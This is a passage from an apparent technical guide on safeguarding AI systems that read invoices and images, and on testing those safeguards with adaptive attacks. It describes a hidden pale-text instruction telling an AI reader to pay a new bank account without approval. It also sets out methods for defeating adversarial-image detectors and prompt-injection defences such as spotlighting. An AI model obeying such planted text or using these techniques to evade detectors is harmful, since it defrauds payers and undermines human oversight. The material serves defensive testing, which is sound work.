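The model that reads the invoice has no access to payments. It fills in a form with the supplier's name, order number, quantity, unit price, tax and total. Software then makes three checks:

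1. It adds up the lines and gets £1,824, which differs from the total on the form.
2. It finds the purchase order, which is for 40 chairs at £38 plus tax. The company therefore owes at most £1,824.
3. It finds the supplier in the company's register and takes the bank account from there, never from the invoice.

The first two checks fail, so the software blocks the payment. It sends a clerk the part of the image that shows the total, at full size, along with the model's reading and the purchase order. The clerk notices the crease and enters £1,824. The software repeats the checks with the new figure. They pass, so it asks the clerk to approve a payment of £1,824 to the account on file. After approval, it pays the supplier and logs the original image, the pixels the model received, the first reading and the correction.

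If the clerk's time costs £2 and the error would cost £6,000, then under the rule for withholding answers the agent could skip this review only if its confidence were above about 99.97 percent, which is more than any model's reading of a creased photograph warrants.

Other faults could produce the same false total, and some of them would get past one or more of the checks:

| Cause of the £7,824 reading | Do the lines add up? | Does it match the order? | Would the model's image reveal the error? |
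|---|---|---|---|
| A crease through the total | No | No | Yes |
| A perturbation that changes the model's reading of every figure consistently | Yes | No | Yes |
| A lost transparency layer that reveals a different invoice | Yes | No | Only beside the original |
| A supplier who really bills too much | Yes | No | No |

The purchase order exposes all four only because it is for exactly these chairs. If they were one delivery from a much larger order, £7,824 might be less than the company still owed, and a consistent false reading would pass both software checks. An electricity bill has no purchase order, but the software could compare it with earlier bills and send any large difference to the clerk.

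Suppose the same invoice has a hidden instruction in pale text at the bottom, which says that the supplier has a new bank account and tells the reader to pay at once, without approval. The form has no field for an account number, and the reading model can't make payments, so the text can't redirect the money. But because suppliers do sometimes change banks, the form could include a yes-or-no field for any mention of new bank details. If the answer is yes, the clerk should call the supplier's number on file before anyone edits the register, because the number on the invoice may belong to the attacker.

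## Testing the safeguards

The furniture company has to test its safeguards, because even one that sounds sensible may fail on real invoices. Such tests are easy to get wrong. Researchers have often reported excellent results for defences against adversarial images, and other researchers have then defeated those defences with attacks designed specifically for them. A good test therefore includes an attack designed to defeat the company's own safeguards, along with simpler runs that help explain any failure.

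### The same questions under seven conditions

The tester collects several hundred images of the kind the service receives, each with a question and a known answer, and asks the same questions under seven conditions. The tester runs each condition once with the safeguards on and once with them off, to tell whether a safeguard prevented an error or the model would have answered correctly anyway.

| Condition | Compare with | What the difference measures |
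|---|---|---|
| Clean image | The same run without safeguards | What the safeguards cost honest users |
| No image | Clean image | How much the answers depend on the image |
| One pixel added to the height or width | Clean image | Answers that change for no good reason |
| Ordinary corruption | Clean image | The effect of accidental damage |
| Random noise within the attacker's budget | Clean image | The effect of a change of that size |
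| Known adversarial images | Random noise | The effect of choosing the direction of the change |
| Adaptive attack | Known adversarial images | The effect of knowing the safeguards |

A system that receives no image should withhold its answer, since models often describe pictures that never arrived. Questions that a model can answer correctly without the image are poor tests of image damage. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide the accuracy lost to a distortion by the accuracy that the image contributes. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the worst distortion removed 30.2 of the 48.2 points that the image contributed on MMBench, or 63 percent. On MMMU-Pro it removed only 9.0 points, but the image contributed just 11.4, so the proportional loss was larger, at 79 percent.

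Resizing an image by one pixel shows how often answers change without an attack, since even one extra pixel can alter how a model splits the image into tiles, and therefore its answer. If 5 percent of answers change after the resize and 6 percent after an attack, the attack has had little effect. The test should include image sizes just below and just above a point where the tiling changes.

The corruption run should include rotated photos with orientation tags, transparent files and unusual colour profiles as well as blur and compression, because detectors and purifiers mostly miss rendering faults. Accuracy alone can miss the damage. If a model's confidence in a correct answer falls from 90 to 40 percent, its accuracy stays the same, but a system that answers only above 80 percent confidence will now withhold the answer. Sui and colleagues track the gap between confidence and correctness,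 which grows from 0.1 to 0.6 in this example. They found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' confidence less reliable.

For the noise run, software changes each channel value by the full budget, for example 16 levels, choosing at random whether to add or subtract. No attack within the budget can change the values more. If the model handles the noise but fails on the known adversarial images, the direction of the changes caused the failure. If both do similar damage, the system is fragile in general.

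### Why fixed attacks overstate a defence

Attackers usually compute the images in a fixed set against a model without the defence under test, so an extra step such as a slight blur may spoil the perturbations. A good score on such a set shows that the defence stops people who reuse old images or methods. But an attacker who knows about the blur can include it in the optimisation and find a perturbation that survives it.

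Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against three attackers. One didn't know that a detector existed, one knew everything about it, and one knew its type and how it was trained but not its parameters. Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers had believed, even against the attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack.

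Two of the detectors were neural networks trained to recognise attacked images. When the attacker didn't know about the detector, they caught about 98 percent of attacked images of handwritten digits. Their designers had made no claims about CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and there the detectors could catch 70 percent of attacks only by also flagging 40 percent of clean images. Carlini and Wagner then treated the classifier and detector as a single network with an extra label, "attacked", and searched for perturbations that produced a wrong label other than that one. On the digits this succeeded every time and needed only about 10 percent more distortion than attacking the classifier alone.

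A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand fully informed attackers. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes harmful perturbations harder to find but doesn't remove them. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values, a tiny change usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and an optimiser can't use it to find a perturbation.

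The researchers completely defeated six of the seven defenses that masked gradients and partly defeated the other. They used two techniques that Fu and colleagues later applied to DiffCAP. One computes the gradient as if a step that is hard to differentiate left the image unchanged, and the other averages the gradient over many random draws. Adversarial training didn't mask gradients and held up better, keeping 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attacks could change each pixel value by up to about 8/255 of its range.

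By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than the designers' attempts. But no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, so the team concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing.

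One of their methods is especially relevant to vision-language models. It changes an image until its representation inside the network matches that of a genuine picture of something else, leaving little for a detector to find. Transfer attacks such as O-Attack do much the same to an encoder's output. This record is also consistent with Tramèr's later proof that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

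### A defence that fell from 62 to 11 percent

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a classifier that receives each picture at four resolutions, with random noise and small shifts added. It combines predictions from several of the network's layers using a rule, CrossMax, that stops one overconfident prediction from deciding the result. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, they reported about 72 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories.

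These figures came from AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks, which is a good reason to believe them. Another is that when the researchers optimised an image to make the classifier report a given object, the image also looked like that object to a person, as tends to happen with robust models.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier from its published code and attacked it in stages. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

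| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient also averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and other standard refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Removing CrossMax from the attacker's copy did the most damage on CIFAR-10, because the rule had been masking the gradient. Perturbations computed without it still worked on the full defence. The test used 100 images per dataset, so each figure could be off by several points, but a fall of 50 points is far too large to be chance. The attack didn't cover the strongest versions of the defence, which added adversarial training, because nobody had released those models.

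Zhang and colleagues also tested the original evaluation. They retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial version nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found an adversarial version only 60 percent of the time, so its failure to find one in the original evaluation was poor evidence that none existed.

Their own first report also contained a mistake, which Fort found. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured the perturbation at each stage from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture, so the total perturbation could grow to ten times the permitted size. For the corrected version, one program saved the finished images and a separate program tested them against the original data and defence.

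### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

The same problem has reappeared in defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against harmful requests and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most. One of the twelve was spotlighting, which Microsoft uses to mark untrusted input. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1 percent of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

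These attacks were in text, so the rates don't carry over to altered pictures, though they are relevant to instructions hidden in images. Nasr and colleagues also note that simple optimisation programs are far better than people working by hand at finding image perturbations, while skilled people still beat the programs at text attacks. An operator therefore needs someone who can write an optimiser for the pixel attacks and someone inventive to devise the hidden instructions and false pop-ups.

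Recent image defences vary widely in how hard their designers tried to break them. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) computes its attacks on CLIP without any defence, and argues that this is realistic because attackers will know the public model but not what protects it. That may be true of many attackers today, but it becomes less likely once a defence is published and widely used. Kadvil and colleagues also tested only common attacks in their standard form.

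Other designers have tested their safeguards against attackers who adapt to them. *PDA*, which randomly rewords the question, includes a test against an attacker who optimises over those rewordings. Fares and colleagues gave their attacker access to every model that MirrorCheck might use, and a trainable substitute for its text step, which would otherwise block the gradient. *ATAC* (2025), which corrects CLIP's embeddings, reports that some of its protection survives an adaptive attack.

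These are better tests, but the designers ran them on their own defences, as did most designers of the thirteen defences defeated in 2020. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) found that existing defences of this type for CLIP deteriorate sharply as attacks get stronger, even when the attacks aren't tailored to them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, guarantees and enough scalability for deployed multimodal systems.

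### Running an adaptive attack

The testers should have experience breaking defences and should not have built the safeguards they are testing. They need the source code and thresholds of every safeguard. If the model belongs to a commercial provider, the testers can't get its weights, but they can attack the operator's own safeguards directly and use open models as surrogates for the provider's model.

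1. **Check that the attack works with the safeguards off.** If it fails on the unprotected system, its failure on the protected one says nothing about the safeguards.
2. **Include every processing step in the optimisation.** This covers resizing, compression and purification. The testers should average over random steps and approximate those that have no useful gradient.
3. **Attack the detector and the model together.** The optimiser should look for an image that produces the wrong answer and also keeps the detector's score below its threshold.
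4. **Increase the budget and the number of steps.** Success should rise, and with no limit on the pixel changes it should reach 100 percent.
5. **Save the finished images as PNG files.** A separate program then measures the largest change to any pixel value and uploads the files as a user would.

Athalye and colleagues list other checks for a faulty attack. An attack with many small steps should succeed more often than one with a single step, and an attacker who has the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Random noise should never cause failures that optimisation misses, so the noise run also helps test the attack. If any of these checks fails, the testers should repair their attack before they conclude that the defence works.

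### What to report

A single attack success rate can make a useless system look perfect. The percentages in this example are invented.

| System | Clean images: right / wrong / withheld | Attacked images: right / wrong / withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 90 / 10 / 0 | 20 / 80 / 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Selective safeguards | 86 / 6 / 8 | 40 / 15 / 45 |

A test that counts only wrong answers on attacked images gives a perfect score to a system that refuses to answer anything. Published results can have a milder form of this problem. Multi-Shield, for example, avoided wrong answers on attacked images almost entirely by withholding answers.

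Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 5, a withheld answer carries a penalty of 1, and 1 image in 1,000 is an attack. The average penalty per image is then 0.50 with no safeguards, 1.00 if the model refuses every image, and 0.38 with selective safeguards. Because attacks are so rare, nearly all of the improvement over no safeguards comes from fewer mistakes on clean images.

A full report needs these figures:

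- **Clean accuracy lost**, compared with the same system without safeguards.
- **Wrong answers and withheld answers**, counted separately for each of the seven conditions.
- **False alarms**, at a threshold the operator fixed beforehand on other images. A threshold chosen on the test images will look better than it is.
- **Harmful actions completed**, if the system is an agent. Commands that the model wrote but that did no harm, as in most of the *AgentHijack* runs, belong in a separate count.
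- **The attacker's budget and access**, including the pixel limit, number of queries, computing time, working hours, and what the testers knew.
- **Cost per image**, in time and money, with a separate figure for flagged images. If flagged images take much longer, as they do with VALD, an attacker could slow a service down by sending many suspicious pictures.

### How many trials are enough

If a system fails 1 percent of the time, the chance that 300 independent trials all succeed is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. A test with no failures in 300 trials therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In general, *n* trials without a failure rule out rates above about 3 / *n* at the same confidence level.

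| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. Even a true failure rate of 1 percent may be too high if attackers can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The trials have to be independent. Ten questions about each of 30 invoices make 300 trials, but if trials on the same invoice tend to succeed or fail together, they provide closer to 30 trials' worth of evidence. Adaptive testers also learn from each attempt, so they should develop their attack on one set of images, fix the method, and then count its successes on a fresh set. They should still optimise a perturbation for each new image.

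The limit applies only to the attack tested. Even if 3,000 trials with old adversarial images produce harmless results, a new attack might still succeed nearly every time. Testing a different attack or using a better team of testers can reduce that uncertainty, but repeating the same attack can't.

When the same questions are asked under two conditions, the tester should count the answers that change in each direction. Suppose compression turns 30 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right in a set of 1,000. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, but a difference at least this large would occur about a fifth of the time if changes in both directions were equally likely.

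### When a model marks the answers

Software can check a dose or an invoice total against the known value. Free descriptions are harder to score, so researchers often use another language model as a judge. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* used a small model to judge whether each attack had worked. If the attack was meant to make the image pass for a particular picture, the judge checked whether the description fitted that picture. Otherwise, it checked whether the description differed in meaning from that of the original image. In this second check, the judge could mistake a harmless rewording for a successful attack, so testers should also give it pairs of descriptions of the same clean image and count how often it labels them different.

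*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how badly model judges can do under attack. In a text-only test, it compared their ratings of answers to harmful requests with people's ratings. On a balanced sample, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. The full set contained 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had marked as harmful. The paper's counts imply that people agreed on 1,437 of them, or 22 percent, although the paper prints that percentage beside the harmless answers. Some attacks generate many answers and keep the one rated most harmful, which favours answers that the judge has misread.

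Whether an answer is harmful is often less clear than whether a description mentions an elephant, so judges of image descriptions may well be more accurate. They still need checking. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a sample that both people and the judge have marked. The sample gives the judge's sensitivity, the share of real successes it recognises, and its specificity, the share of failures it recognises. The standard correction is

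true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, a reported attack success rate of 12 percent corrects to 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8.2 percent. If no attack had succeeded, the same judge would report a rate of about 5 percent. False positives therefore make up a larger share of the reported successes as the defence improves.

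The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate in the test as in the sample. The rates may differ because answers produced under attack can be stranger than ordinary ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers justify using one sample for several models, and that they report confidence intervals and the judge's own error rates. It warns that even a small remaining bias can reverse the ranking of two models with nearly equal scores.

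If a test has a few hundred trials, people can check every reported success, as Nasr and colleagues did, and a random sample of the reported failures. A judge that reads images should get the original picture, not the altered one, because the perturbation might mislead it too.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the combination of model, software and settings tested. A new resizing library can change every pixel the model receives, and commercial providers may update a model without notice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left commercial models out of its main comparison partly for this reason. Operators should record the exact versions with every result and rerun the clean, no-image, one-pixel and corruption conditions after any change to the model, image software or provider. They should also set detector thresholds again, because a new encoder can shift all the scores.

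Rerunning the saved adversarial images after an update takes little effort and can reveal that an old weakness has returned. But if the images no longer work, the system hasn't necessarily become safer. The attackers computed the perturbations for particular pixels, and a slightly different resizing method may have spoiled them, as moving the picture on the page did in the *AgentHijack* tests. Testers have to compute the attack again for the new version before they can say whether the weakness has gone.
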